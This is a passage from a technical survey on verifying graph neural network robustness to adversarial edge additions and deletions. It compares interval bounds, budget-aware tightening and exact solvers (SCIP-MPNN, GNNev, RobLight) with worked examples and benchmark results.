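Leaving out the budget loses nothing if the budget covers every harmful change. In a one-layer sum network, the harmful changes are deleting edges that help the margin and adding edges that hurt it. If the budget covers all of them, the bound on the margin is exact, as long as the calculation subtracts one class's weights from the other's before computing the bound. For example, a budget of ten deletions covers every harmful deletion at a node with two incoming edges.

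Plain intervals for binary features have the same defect, and the methods for feature flips fix it by accounting for the budget in the first layer. This works for features because they enter the network only in that layer, but edges are used in every layer. If each node's bound allows two edge changes, the intervals can include two changes at one node and two different changes at another, even though the attacker can make only two in total. Bounds that account for the edge budget at each node can therefore remove much of the looseness, but not all of it.

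### Scores that depend on the same edge

Suppose one unknown edge affects two classes equally, and let $a$ be 1 if the edge exists and 0 if it doesn't. The predicted class has the score $2 + 2a$ and its rival has $1 + 2a$, so the margin is 1 whether or not the edge exists. Interval bounds treat the scores separately, placing them in $[2,4]$ and $[1,3]$, so the lower bound on the margin is $2 - 3 = -1$.

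The budget is irrelevant here, since there is only one edge and the attacker may change it. A noisy feature would cause the same kind of error. Replace $a$ by a feature $x$ with noise of up to $\varepsilon$, and the interval bound on the margin becomes

$$(2 + 2x - 2\varepsilon) - (1 + 2x + 2\varepsilon) = 1 - 4\varepsilon .$$

The bound is positive for any noise below 1/4. The unknown edge corresponds to $x = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, which gives a bound of −1. In both cases, the bound is loose because the scores are bounded separately, but the looseness shrinks with the noise for a feature and is fixed for an edge.

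If the edge acts in the last layer, subtracting the class weights first solves the problem, because the message then contributes $2a - 2a = 0$ to the margin. Lu and colleagues apply the same idea inside the network by multiplying messages by the learned weights before aggregating them. Suppose a neighbour across an unknown edge holds the vector $(1, 1)$, and the next unit subtracts the second entry from the first. Aggregating first gives the interval $[0,1]$ for each entry and $[-1,1]$ for the difference. Multiplying first gives a message of $1 - 1 = 0$, which contributes 0 whether or not the edge exists. Lu and colleagues prove that multiplying first never gives worse bounds for sums and means. It does not work for the maximum, which can take its two entries from different neighbours.

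As with feature noise, neither remedy works across a ReLU. If the margin is the difference between two hidden units, $2 + 2a$ and $1 + 2a$, the bound is −1 again.

### The same edge in two layers

Interval propagation represents an unknown edge as the interval $[0,1]$ in each layer, without requiring the edge to be present in both layers or absent from both.

Take two nodes $u$ and $v$, both with feature 1, and an undirected unknown edge $a$ between them. In the first layer, each node subtracts its neighbour's value from 1 and applies ReLU. In the second, each node receives its neighbour's new value. Then

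$$h_u = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a), \qquad z_v = a\, h_u = a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a).$$

Without the edge, $u$ holds 1 but cannot send it to $v$. With the edge, $u$ can reach $v$ but holds 0. The output is 0 in both graphs. Let $z_v$ be the score of the rival class and give the predicted class a constant score of 1/2, so that the margin is $1/2 - z_v$. Three ways of treating the edge lead to different results:

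| Treatment of the edge | Largest $z_v$ | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, the same in both layers | 0 | 0.5 |
| Any fraction, the same in both layers | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The interval $[0,1]$ in each layer separately | 1 | −0.5 |

The expression $a(1-a)$ reaches its maximum of 0.25 at $a = 1/2$. Allowing fractional edges loosens the bound here because the output multiplies the edge by itself. The prediction can still be certified if both layers use the same fraction. The certificate fails only when the edge can be absent in the first layer and present in the second.

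Sometimes the separate treatment of layers causes the whole error. Let a directed edge $a$ run from $u$, which holds 1, to $v$, which holds 0. In the first layer each node adds the incoming message to its own value, so $v$ then holds $a$ and $u$ still holds 1. In the second layer $v$ subtracts the incoming message from its own value:

$$z_v = a - a \cdot 1 = 0.$$

A shared fraction gives 0 as well. Interval propagation computes $[0,1] - [0,1] = [-1,1]$.

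Using the same edges in every layer also makes it hard to reuse the better methods for feature changes. The polyhedra of Chen and colleagues rely on fixed edges, which keep every step except ReLU linear in the features. When an edge is unknown, the next layer multiplies it by a hidden value that may already depend on the same edge, so the result is no longer linear. Hojny and colleagues say this is why several standard bounding methods for ordinary networks are difficult to apply to changing graphs.

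Trained networks show a similar effect. Zügner and Günnemann compared two ways of handling the products of edges and hidden values in a GCN on Cora-ML. At the same edge budgets, their branch-and-bound method proved many more predictions robust than a linear relaxation did. Treating these products too coarsely can therefore leave many robust predictions uncertified. The comparison does not measure how loose intervals are, because the relaxation was not interval propagation.

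### Sums and degrees that share their edges

Suppose a node averages its own value with those of up to four possible neighbours, and all five values are 1. The mean is 1 whatever the attacker does. Separate intervals for the sum and the number of terms give

$$\frac{[1,5]}{[1,5]} = [0.2,\, 5].$$

No graph produces the lower limit of 0.2, which comes from dividing one node's value by a count of five, or the upper limit of 5, which comes from dividing the sum of five nodes' values by a count of one.

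If every node in a larger graph has the same choice, the interval is $[0.04, 25]$ after two layers and $[0.008, 125]$ after three. The true value is still 1 however many edges change, so an edge budget would not remove this looseness.

Interval propagation can avoid this error. To find the upper limit of a mean, Lu and colleagues sort the possible neighbours by their largest values, in descending order, and add them one at a time. After each addition they divide the sum by the number of neighbours included so far, and they use the largest of these averages as the limit. In the example, every average is 1. But the rule treats each hidden unit separately, so one unit's bound can include a neighbour that another unit's bound leaves out. Liu and colleagues avoid this in their exact method by using one degree for all units of a node and computing it from the same edge variables as the messages.

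In a GCN, a node's degree also affects the weights of the messages it sends. Ladner and colleagues note that the inverse square root of the degree is harder to approximate when degrees are small. Going from degree 1 to 2 lowers $1/\sqrt d$ by 0.29, while going from 10 to 11 lowers it by only 0.015. They suspect that this contributed to their method verifying a smaller share of graphs on ENZYMES than on a second protein dataset. An attacker has fewer edge changes to choose from in a sparse graph, but each one affects the normalization more.

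The triangle example combines the problems with degrees and layers. The unknown edge either exists or does not, so there is no budget to leave out. The degree of node 1, counting itself, is 3 with the edge and 2 without it. Carrying out the calculation for node 1's output gives these intervals:

| Calculation | Output of node 1 | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Both possible graphs, each computed separately | $[0.88, 1.03]$ | 0.15 |
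| Best possible interval for each message weight, layers separate | $[0.53, 1.56]$ | 1.02 |
| Separate intervals for the edge, the degrees and the layers | $[0.53, 1.94]$ | 1.41 |

The full interval calculation gives an interval about nine times too wide. Its lower limit combines no message across the unknown edge with a weight of 1/3 on node 1's own value, but without the edge that weight would be 1/2. Its upper limit gives the message across the unknown edge a weight of 1/2, although that weight never exceeds 1/3. Using the tightest possible interval for every weight removes only the second error.

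Intervals give the exact range on each of the two graphs separately, because the edges are then fixed and no learned weight is negative. All the looseness in the example comes from letting one edge take different values in the different places it is used. This supports Ladner and colleagues' explanation. It also shows why computing bounds with an unknown edge fixed to 0 and then to 1 can tighten them sharply, and why methods that keep the edge's occurrences linked can do so without examining both graphs.

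### How the width grows with depth

Under sum aggregation, the width of a node's interval has two parts. Every possible neighbour contributes the width of its message, and every unknown edge also contributes the distance between that message's interval and zero. Before the ReLU,

$$\overline z_v - \underline z_v = \sum_{\text{possible } u} (\overline m_u - \underline m_u) \;+\; \sum_{\text{unknown } u} \mathrm{dist}\big(0, [\underline m_u, \overline m_u]\big),$$

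where the possible neighbours are those with a fixed or an unknown edge to $v$. If the features are exact, the first sum is zero in the first layer, and all the width comes from the sizes of the unknown messages. In the second layer, the first sum also matters. It includes nodes that are not neighbours in the original graph, and their intervals are already wide.

To see the growth, let every node hold a single positive number, starting at $x$, and let every layer multiply messages by the positive weight $w$ without a bias. ReLU then has no effect. If each node has $f$ fixed and $k$ unknown incoming edges, the first interval has width $k w x$. Each further layer multiplies the width by at least $(f+k)w$, so after $L$ layers

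$$\text{width} \;\ge\; \big((f+k)\,w\big)^{L-1}\, k\, w\, x .$$

For feature noise of up to $\varepsilon$ on a fixed graph where every node has $d$ neighbours, the width is $2\varepsilon\,(dw)^L$. This width and the width for unknown edges both grow exponentially with depth, but the base for unknown edges contains the number of possible neighbours instead of the actual number. In networks with many units per node, the sizes of the learned weights replace $w$ in both formulas.

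The table applies these formulas to a directed graph in which every node has three incoming neighbours and 997 other possible ones. All features and weights are 1. The last column counts all 1,000 nodes, including the three original neighbours.

| Layers | Original value | Features within 1%, edges fixed | Any edge may disappear | Any edge may appear or disappear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.97 to 3.03 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 1,000 |
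| 2 | 9 | 8.91 to 9.09 | 0 to 9 | 0 to 1 million |
| 3 | 27 | 26.73 to 27.27 | 0 to 27 | 0 to 1 billion |

With deletions only, the intervals widen by a factor of 3 per layer, the same rate as for feature noise, but they start much wider because they extend from zero to the node's full original value. With additions, the intervals widen by a factor of 1,000 per layer.

The true range grows far more slowly if the attacker has a budget. After two layers, the output counts the two-step paths that end at the target. Adding or deleting one of the target's incoming edges changes this count by three. With two changes, the output lies between 3 and 15, while the interval bound for additions and deletions runs from 0 to a million.

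If a bound for mean aggregation treats the sum and the number of terms together, it stays within the range of the values being averaged, so the number of possible neighbours no longer multiplies the interval's width in each layer. A possible neighbour with an extreme value can still pull the bound far from the original mean, even if the budget would allow that neighbour only a small share of the average. If the sum and the degree have separate intervals, the interval for the mean again widens exponentially, as in the sequence from $[0.2,5]$ to $[0.008,125]$.

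### When the bounds are vacuous and when they are usable

The derivation suggests that interval bounds fail for sum aggregation over several layers when edges can be added between any two nodes and the bound includes no budget. On Cora, each node has on average two incoming edges but 2,707 possible ones, so every layer can widen the intervals by a factor more than a thousand times larger than the one for feature noise. A prediction could then get a certificate only if almost no node in the graph could send a harmful message. Bounding degrees separately can make the intervals nearly useless under averaging too, even with a budget.

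Deletions in sparse graphs are the most favourable case for interval bounds. A node with two incoming edges can lose at most two messages, so a budget of ten deletions rules out no combination of deletions at that node. The bounds should work best in shallow networks, where an edge has little opportunity to enter the computation more than once.

Lu and colleagues provide indirect evidence on how much the budget matters in this setting. Their exact search computes intervals for the current set of unknown edges. If these do not settle the question, it fixes one edge and tries again. They ran it on networks with four layers, allowing up to ten deletions, both with bounds that use the budget and with bounds that ignore it. To measure the size of the search, they use a number $\alpha$ such that the search makes

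$$2^{\alpha(|F|+1)}$$

calls for $|F|$ unknown edges. On Cora with sum aggregation, $\alpha$ averaged 0.29 in both versions. On Citeseer, where nodes have 1.42 incoming edges on average, it was 0.42 in both. Ignoring the budget barely affected the search on these graphs, which is what the small number of incoming edges would suggest.

The same experiment also indicates that intervals are often too loose in four-layer networks, even for deletions. If the first set of intervals settles a case, the search makes one call and $\alpha$ is 0. With 29 unknown edges, an $\alpha$ of 0.29 corresponds to about 400 calls, which is far fewer than the roughly 500 million possible graphs but still more than one interval calculation. For robust predictions, Lu and colleagues found that the number of calls rose steadily with the number of unknown edges. The budget made little difference, so the shared edges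 are a likely reason.

Intervals are also more likely to be useful when only a few edges are unknown, whatever the graph's size. But with ten unknown edges and exact features, running the network on all 1,024 possible graphs gives an exact answer. Intervals are more useful if the features are also noisy, or if a few dozen edges are unknown, which leaves too many possible graphs to enumerate.

No published result seems to give the share of predictions that intervals without a budget can certify alone when edges change. Hojny and colleagues start an exact solver from such intervals, so the number of cases solved also depends on the solver. Lu and colleagues likewise report results for their full search. Zügner and Günnemann include no interval baseline. The interval method in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) covers only feature changes, because it assigns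 an infinite cost to changing an edge.

Lu and colleagues' results suggest an upper limit for deletions. For their four-layer sum networks, they computed the largest number of deletions that each prediction can withstand. They list 1,447 of Cora's 2,708 nodes as robust, which appears to mean that no number of deletions changes their predictions. Intervals without a budget cover every possible deletion, so if that reading is right, they could certify at most about 54% of the nodes, even counting the 17 cases that ran out of time as robust. On Citeseer the limit is about 73%. These figures include any nodes without incoming edges, whose predictions deletions cannot affect. It is unknown how close interval propagation comes to either limit.

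## Interval bounds that count the edge budget, and exact search

An interval bound can account for the edge budget at each node with little extra computation. Hojny and colleagues start from the node's real neighbours, calculate how much each edge change would lower the bound, and apply only the changes that lower it most, up to the budget. They call this static bounds tightening because it runs once, before any search begins.

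### Applying only the most harmful changes

For one unit of node $v$, let $\ell_u$ be the lower limit of the message from node $u$ after multiplication by the learned weights. Let $N(v)$ be the current neighbours of $v$, and let $q$ be the number of edges into $v$ that the attacker may change. Deleting an edge takes $\ell_u$ out of the sum and adding one puts it in, so changing the edge from $u$ shifts the lower limit by

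$$\delta_u = \begin{cases} -\ell_u & \text{if } u \in N(v),\\ \ \ \ \ell_u & \text{if } u \notin N(v). \end{cases}$$

Because the node sums its messages, these shifts add up. With bias $b$, the lower limit before the ReLU is

$$\underline z_v = b + \sum_{u \in N(v)} \ell_u + \big(\text{sum of the } q \text{ most negative } \delta_u\big),$$

where the last term has fewer than $q$ entries if fewer shifts are negative. The upper limit uses the upper limits of the messages and the $q$ largest positive shifts. Apart from sorting the shifts, this costs no more than ordinary interval propagation. In the experiments, computing all the starting bounds took about 0.005 seconds, with or without the budget.

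Hojny and colleagues illustrate the method with six nodes, weights of 1 and no bias. Node 0 currently receives values from itself and from nodes 1 and 2. The attacker may make three changes, which can include removing the message node 0 sends to itself.

| Sender | Interval | Edge to node 0 now | Shift of the lower limit if it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [1, 2] | yes | −1 |
| 1 | [2, 3] | yes | −2 |
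| 2 | [3, 4] | yes | −3 |
| 3 | [−4, −3] | no | −4 |
| 4 | [−3, −2] | no | −3 |
| 5 | [−2, −1] | no | −2 |

Without a budget, the interval for node 0 is $[-9, 9]$. Reaching the lower limit takes six changes, removing all three positive senders and adding all three negative ones. With the budget, we compute the lower limit by starting from $1 + 2 + 3 = 6$ and applying the three largest reductions, which gives $6 - 4 - 3 - 3 = -4$. The upper limit remains 9 because every possible change would lower it, so the interval is now $[-4, 9]$.

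It shrinks again once a search has fixed some of the edges. The same calculation then applies to the modified graph with whatever budget remains:

| Decision | Changes left | Interval for node 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 3 | [−4, 9] |
| Remove node 1 | 2 | [−3, 6] |
| Keep node 2 | 2 | [−3, 6] |
| Leave node 3 out | 2 | [−1, 6] |
| Add node 4 | 1 | [−1, 4] |

Leaving node 3 out uses none of the budget, since node 3 was not a sender originally. It still raises the lower limit by 2, because this rules out the most harmful addition.

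### The budget starts afresh at every node

For a single unit in the first layer, the bound is exact if the attacker may use all of $q$ at that node. In later layers it is usually loose, because the calculation for each node allows the attacker the full budget again.

For example, the target in a directed tree might have three incoming neighbours, each with three of its own, and so on. Every node starts with the value 1, each layer sums the incoming messages, and the attacker may delete one edge in the whole graph. The best attack cuts an edge into the target, which removes a third of the target's final value, but the interval calculation removes a third of the incoming sum at every node in every layer.

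| Layers | Original value | True worst case, one deletion | Bound with the budget | Bound without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 27 | 18 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 81 | 54 | 16 | 0 |

Reaching 16 in the four-layer case would take 15 deletions. An attacker who could delete one edge at every node, with no limit on the total, could make all 15, so 16 would be the true worst case. In this tree, the bound is therefore exact for a local budget and loose only because of the global budget.

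The bounds also apply the budget separately to each unit of a single node. Suppose a node sums the vectors of two neighbours, $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, and the attacker may delete one edge. Deleting the edge to the first neighbour reduces the first entry of the sum to 0, and deleting the edge to the second reduces the second entry to 0. Both lower bounds are therefore 0, although a single deletion always leaves one entry at 2.

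### Multiplying by the weights before aggregating

Part of this last error disappears if the calculation applies the learned weights before aggregating. Suppose the next unit adds the two entries of the sum. Aggregating first gives it a lower limit of $0 + 0 = 0$. Applying the weights first turns each neighbour's vector into a single message of 2, so deleting one neighbour leaves the true worst case of 2.

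For sums, the result of Lu and colleagues that this order never gives a worse bound has a short proof. It is enough to look at one neighbour across an unknown edge. Let its vector lie between $l$ and $h$, and write the unit's weights as $w^+ - w^-$, with both parts non-negative. Aggregating first lets each entry range from $\min(0,l)$ to $\max(0,h)$, so the upper limits of the neighbour's contribution under the two orders are

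$$\underbrace{w^+\!\cdot\max(0,h) - w^-\!\cdot\min(0,l)}_{\text{aggregate first}} \quad\text{and}\quad \underbrace{\max\big(0,\; w^+\!\cdot h - w^-\!\cdot l\big)}_{\text{multiply first}} .$$

The left expression is at least as large as the right one because it is never negative and is at least $w^+\!\cdot h - w^-\!\cdot l$. The second bound holds because $\max(0,h) \ge h$ and $\min(0,l) \le l$. The gap arises because aggregating first allows some entries of a vector to be included without the others, whereas an edge carries the whole vector or none of it.

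The static tightening formula already has the better order, since it ranks the edges by their weighted messages. But each unit of the next layer ranks them separately, so two units can rely on different deletions.

### Bounds for the maximum and the mean

In their tool GNNev, Liu and colleagues extend the budget-aware bounds to two other aggregations. The possible neighbours of a node fall into three sets: $C$, whose edges are fixed; $D$, whose edges the attacker may delete; and $P$, whose edges the attacker may add. Let $s$ be the number of changes allowed.

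For the maximum, additions cannot lower the result as long as some neighbour remains. The lower limit therefore comes from deleting the $s$ members of $D$ with the largest lower limits and taking the largest lower limit among the remaining neighbours. The upper limit is the largest upper limit in all three sets, since adding a single neighbour is enough to reach it. GNNev treats a node that can lose all its neighbours separately. It gives the node the value 0, but if budget remains, the attacker may instead connect it to one neighbour with a negative value.

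The mean is harder, because a change alters both the sum and the number of terms. If the attacker makes exactly $i$ deletions and $j$ additions, however, the number of terms is known, and the mean is smallest when the sum is. Write $S_k(X)$ for the sum of the $k$ smallest lower limits in a set $X$. Then the lower limit is

$$\min_{i + j \le s}\; \frac{\sum_{u \in C} \ell_u + S_{|D|-i}(D) + S_j(P)}{|C| + |D| - i + j},$$

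where $i$ is at most $|D|$ and $j$ at most $|P|$. Here $\ell_u$ is the lower limit of the neighbour's value, and if no neighbour remains the mean is 0. The upper limit replaces smallest by largest and takes the maximum over $i$ and $j$.

For a fixed number of deletions, adding neighbours in increasing order of their lower limits reduces the mean only while the next limit is below the current mean. Once an addition fails to reduce the mean, no later one can, so the search for the best $j$ can stop there without trying every pair.

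Liu and colleagues give an example with a budget of one edge change. Neighbour A is fixed and has the interval $[0,1]$. The attacker can delete B ($[2,3]$) or C ($[3,5]$), or add D ($[-3,4]$) or E ($[-2,2]$).

| Bound | Without the budget | With the budget | Change that attains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max, lower | −3 | 2 | Delete C |
| Max, upper | 5 | 5 | None |
| Mean, lower | −1.67 | 0.5 | Add D |
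| Mean, upper | 3.33 | 3.25 | Add D |

For the lower limit of the mean, deleting C gives $(0+2)/2 = 1$ and adding D gives $(0+2+3-3)/4 = 0.5$. The −3 in the first row could be raised to 0 even without a budget, because A cannot be removed and so the maximum cannot fall below 0. The rule that Lu and colleagues use gives this value. The budget accounts only for the increase from 0 to 2.

Liu and colleagues also measured the average width of these intervals in trained three-layer networks when the attacker may delete one edge. Amazon and Yelp are graphs used to detect fraud.

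| Graph and aggregation | Layer 1, no budget | Layer 1, with budget | Layer 3, no budget | Layer 3, with budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, sum | 0.67 | 0.58 | 104.66 | 91.94 |
| Cora, mean | 0.73 | 0.42 | 65.96 | 41.60 |
| Amazon, sum | 144.50 | 46.29 | 2,678 | 2,009 |
| Yelp, sum | 11.16 | 1.80 | 7,880 | 712 |
| Yelp, mean | 0.43 | 0.09 | 34.62 | 12.45 |

Counting the edge budget reduces the final interval width by 91% on Yelp with sum aggregation, but by only 12% on Cora, where most nodes have few edges to lose.

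Interval width also grows with depth, by about tenfold per layer on Cora with mean aggregation. The average of several intervals is no wider than the widest of them, so much of this growth must come from the learned weights, which add up the widths of 32 hidden units. Predictions can be robust even when the intervals are this wide. With sum aggregation, GNNev's exact search found that 2,544 of Cora's 2,708 nodes withstand any single edge deletion, at least against the one rival class tested.

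### An edge times a value as four inequalities

Loose intervals can still lead to exact answers if they guide a search. One approach turns the whole network into a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The difficult part is the product $p = a x$ of an edge variable $a$, which is 0 or 1, and a hidden value $x$ that varies as well. If interval propagation has shown that $l \le x \le h$, four linear inequalities describe the product exactly:

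$$\begin{aligned} p &\ge l\,a, & \qquad p &\le x - l\,(1-a),\\ p &\le h\,a, & \qquad p &\ge x - h\,(1-a). \end{aligned}$$

When $a = 0$, the two inequalities on the left force $p = 0$, and the two on the right only require $x$ to stay within its limits. When $a = 1$, the two on the right force $p = x$, and the two on the left only keep $p$ between $l$ and $h$. Similar inequalities, with a binary variable for whether the ReLU is on or off, describe each ReLU whose input has an uncertain sign. Another inequality limits the total number of changed edges.

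The resulting program keeps the dependencies that interval bounds lose. It has one variable for each edge, shared by all layers and units, and each change counts once against the attacker's budget. This encoding suits sum aggregation, where changing one edge doesn't affect the weights of the other messages. GCNs with degree normalization need a different encoding.

Solvers handle such programs by branch and bound. They first allow the binary variables to take fractional values, which leaves a linear program that is much easier to solve. If the smallest margin in this linear program is positive, no attack exists. If its solution sets every binary variable to 0 or 1 and has a negative margin, that solution is an attack. Otherwise the solver picks a binary variable, sets it to 0 in one branch and 1 in the other, and repeats the procedure in each.

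The intervals affect how quickly the solver finishes. Let $x = 2$ and $a = 1/2$, so that the true product is 1. If the interval for $x$ is $[1, 3]$, the four inequalities allow any $p$ between 0.5 and 1.5. If it is $[1.9, 2.1]$, they allow only values between 0.95 and 1.05. With wider intervals, the fractional problem allows more attacks that no graph can produce, and the solver has to branch more often to rule them out. The width of the intervals doesn't change the final answer as long as the solver has time to finish.

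### SCIP-MPNN: the whole network in one program

Hojny and colleagues put all layers into a single program in their tool SCIP-MPNN, named after the open-source solver SCIP and "message-passing neural network". They compared three versions: starting intervals without the budget, static tightening, and tightening that continues during the search. The last version recalculates the intervals in each branch, using the smaller of the node's remaining local budget and the remaining global budget. It adds a new limit only if the current fractional solution violates it, and the limit applies only within that branch. The solver stops as soon as it finds an attack or proves that the margin is positive, so it need not compute the exact worst case.

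The main tests used graph classification with three message-passing layers, sum aggregation, and both additions and deletions. The global budget ranged from 1% to 10% of the graph's edges, and each case had a time limit of two hours. For comparison, Hojny and colleagues ran the programs on Gurobi, a commercial solver, but without tightening during the search because Gurobi does not support such tightening.

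| Graphs and solver | Intervals without budget | Static tightening | Tightening during search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES, SCIP | 5,579 solved, 606 s | 5,831 solved, 231 s | 5,817 solved, 246 s |
| ENZYMES, Gurobi | 5,892 solved, 86 s | 5,895 solved, 75 s | – |
| MUTAG, SCIP | 1,575 solved, 680 s | 1,589 solved, 196 s | 1,589 solved, 208 s |
| MUTAG, Gurobi | 1,589 solved, 35 s | 1,589 solved, 60 s | – |

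The totals are 5,915 cases for ENZYMES and 1,589 for MUTAG, and the times are averages. Static tightening cut SCIP's time by more than half on both collections. It made Gurobi slower on MUTAG because only 44 of the cases were robust. In the others, the solver had to find an attack, and better bounds do not help with that. On the 44 robust cases, static tightening reduced Gurobi's average time from 162 to 74 seconds. Tightening during the search helped SCIP most on the same 44 cases, where SCIP took 238 seconds, compared with 336 with static tightening.

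These numbers say less about the robustness of the networks than about the speed of the solvers. SCIP-MPNN tests one rival class per graph, which is enough for MUTAG with its two classes but leaves out four of the five rivals on ENZYMES. The local budget was also unusual. A node with degree $d_v$ could have

$$q_v = \max(0,\; d_v - d_{\max} + s)$$

edge changes, where $d_{\max}$ is the highest degree in the graph. For $s = 2$, as in the table, only nodes with the highest degree or one less have any budget, and an edge between two nodes can change only if both have some. With this restriction, 3,549 of the ENZYMES cases were robust. With $s = 4$, the number fell to 577 of 5,901, and SCIP with static tightening solved only 4,012.

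Hojny and colleagues also measured how loose the static budget-aware intervals are. On the 44 robust MUTAG cases, they computed tighter limits by solving two linear programs for each variable, one for its smallest value and one for its largest. Each program covers the whole network and allows fractional edges, which are the same in every layer. The static intervals were on average 7% wider than these limits in the first layer, 22% wider in the second and 57% wider in the third. The true excess may be larger, since allowing fractional edges makes the linear-program limits loose too. Computing the tighter limits took an average of 6,045 seconds per case and reduced the solving time only from 336 to 332 seconds, so the static intervals were good enough for exact search.

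On citation networks, where Hojny and colleagues allowed only deletions, the choice of bounds made little difference. With two layers and at most ten deletions in total and five per node, all three versions solved every node of Cora and CiteSeer in less than half a second on average. The version whose bounds ignore the budget was the fastest on Cora, at 0.10 seconds. Against the rival class tested, 82% of Cora's nodes and 88% of CiteSeer's were robust.

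An exact method can still give wrong answers if the solver makes numerical errors. In these experiments, Gurobi reported that some programs had no solution, although SCIP had found solutions to them. Gurobi's developers have since fixed the bug. Hojny and colleagues worked around it by slightly loosening one inequality, but Gurobi then often returned solutions that violated other constraints by more than the permitted tolerance. They excluded all cases where the solvers disagreed, which removed about 15% of the MUTAG cases.

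### GNNev: adding one layer at a time

A program for the whole network can be very large. If a node's neighbourhood contains $N$ nodes, the encoding in GNNev needs up to $N^2$ binary edge variables and a number of real variables proportional to $N^2$ times the total number of units per node. In a citation network, $N$ can grow quickly with each layer.

Liu and colleagues therefore build the program backwards from the output. GNNev first computes budget-aware intervals for all layers. It then gives the solver only the last layer, whose inputs may lie anywhere in their intervals, and the condition that some rival class scores at least as high as the predicted one. If the solver finds no solution, the prediction is robust, because adding the earlier layers would only restrict the possibilities further. If it finds one, GNNev adds the preceding layer and runs the solver again. A solution that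 remains after all layers are in the program is a real attack.

In the first round, all scores already depend on the same set of edges into the target. Later rounds link the hidden values to the values they are computed from and require each edge to have the same state in every layer included so far. GNNev can therefore certify some predictions without examining the outer part of the neighbourhood, which contains most of the nodes. In tests with up to two deletions, this reduced the average time on Cora with sum aggregation to 7.8 seconds, from 9.2 seconds when solving the full program at once. The gain was larger for robust predictions. On CiteSeer with mean aggregation, 82% of them took less time than with the full program.

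Liu and colleagues compared GNNev with SCIP-MPNN on three-layer networks with sum aggregation, allowing only deletions and setting a limit of 300 seconds. They ran both Gurobi versions of SCIP-MPNN and kept the faster result. On Cora with up to two deletions, both tools solved all 2,708 cases, with GNNev averaging 5.1 seconds and SCIP-MPNN 13.9. On CiteSeer with up to ten deletions, the tools were close, with GNNev faster on 1,761 nodes and SCIP-MPNN on 1,548.

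ENZYMES was much harder for both. The table gives the number of its 600 graphs that each tool solved.

| Deletions allowed | SCIP-MPNN | GNNev | Robust among GNNev's solved cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 572 | 600 | 582 |
| 2 | 491 | 495 | 399 |
| 5 | 35 | 152 | 43 |
| 10 | 20 | 210 | 9 |
| 50 | 20 | 544 | 2 |

The middle budgets were the hardest for GNNev. With one deletion, the solver has few graphs to rule out, and with fifty, it can easily find an attack. With five, many predictions may still be robust, but there are already too many graphs for the solver to rule out in time.

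GNNev also supports edge additions, but Liu and colleagues tested them on only a few node pairs. For node classification, they randomly chose one missing incoming edge per node, although a node in Cora has about 2,700 such edges. For graph classification, they chose three. Within these limits, GNNev solved every case on Cora, Amazon and Yelp, but left 152 unsolved on CiteSeer with max aggregation and a budget of ten. The results are exact for an attacker who can add only the sampled edges, and they don't establish robustness to any other addition.

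### RobLight: a cheap bound inside the search

Lu and colleagues do without a general-purpose solver. Their tool, RobLight, runs a depth-first search over the unknown edges and applies two quick tests at every step:

1. It leaves all the remaining unknown edges as they are in the original graph and runs the network. If the prediction changes, this graph is an attack.
2. It computes interval bounds that allow for every remaining unknown edge. If the lower limit of the predicted class's score is above the upper limit of every rival's score, no attack exists in this branch.

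If neither test is conclusive, RobLight fixes one more edge as changed or unchanged and continues. Only changing an edge uses a unit of the budget. When the budget is used up, the branch contains only one graph, and running the network on it gives the answer for that branch.

This design relies on intervals becoming accurate as the search fixes edges. In the earlier example where an undirected edge acts in two layers, the interval bound on the margin starts at −0.5. Once the search fixes the edge, the bound is 0.5 in both branches, so three rounds of tests certify the prediction.

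RobLight's second test compares the two scores separately instead of bounding their difference. An edge that raises both scores equally can therefore delay a certificate until the search has fixed that edge. Lu and colleagues accept such delays because each test is fast. On Cora with sum aggregation, one step took about 0.005 milliseconds on average.

Several refinements make RobLight this fast. It stores the values from the previous step and recalculates only those that the newly fixed edge can affect. It fixes the edges closest to the target first, because they influence the score most directly, and ignores edges in parts of the graph that are no longer connected to the target. It also explores the changed edge before the unchanged one, which tends to find attacks early. On the Cora cases that every variant solved, the average time was 0.002 seconds with all the refinements and 5.1 seconds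 without any.

Multiplying by the weights first contributed to this speedup mostly by making each step faster, rather than by tightening the bounds. Leaving it out raised the exponent $\alpha$, which measures the size of the search, only from 0.29 to 0.30 on Cora. But the time per step rose sixfold, because RobLight then had to repeat the multiplication for every neighbour of a changed node instead of doing it once.

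Lu and colleagues compared the three tools on four-layer networks with sum aggregation and a single rival class. The node cases allowed up to 1, 2, 5 or 10 deletions and had a time limit of 300 seconds each. The graph cases allowed up to five changes, including additions between any two nodes, and had a time limit of 600 seconds. Times are averages over the cases each tool solved.

| Graphs | Cases | RobLight | GNNev | SCIP-MPNN |
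|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10,832 | 10,812 solved, 0.36 s | 7,509 solved, 27 s | 8,912 solved, 54 s |
| CiteSeer | 13,248 | 13,222 solved, 0.13 s | 12,193 solved, 15 s | 12,935 solved, 13 s |
| MUTAG | 1,128 | 1,128 solved, 0.14 s | – | 478 solved, 129 s |
| ENZYMES | 3,600 | 3,385 solved, 16 s | – | 672 solved, 114 s |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to SCIP-MPNN. Because of the Gurobi bug, Lu and colleagues ran it with SCIP, which took about three times as long as Gurobi in the original ENZYMES tests with static tightening. A threefold speedup would not close the gap on Cora, where the average times differ by a factor of about 150. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that RobLight outperforms GNNev. They point out that RobLight handles only edge changes, whereas GNNev can include noisy features, and that RobLight, unlike solvers for integer programs, cannot produce a proof for a separate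 program to check.

When Lu and colleagues allowed free additions and tested all rival classes with sum aggregation, only 58 of the 1,128 MUTAG cases were robust, as were only 160 of the 3,556 ENZYMES cases that RobLight solved. Even a perfect bound could certify only about 5% of the solved cases on such networks, and most of the uncertified cases would be ones where a real attack exists. In the deletion tests on Cora, RobLight proved 6,824 of 10,832 cases (63%) robust against all rivals, so loose bounds can miss far more robust cases there.

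### Remaining limits on depth and edge additions

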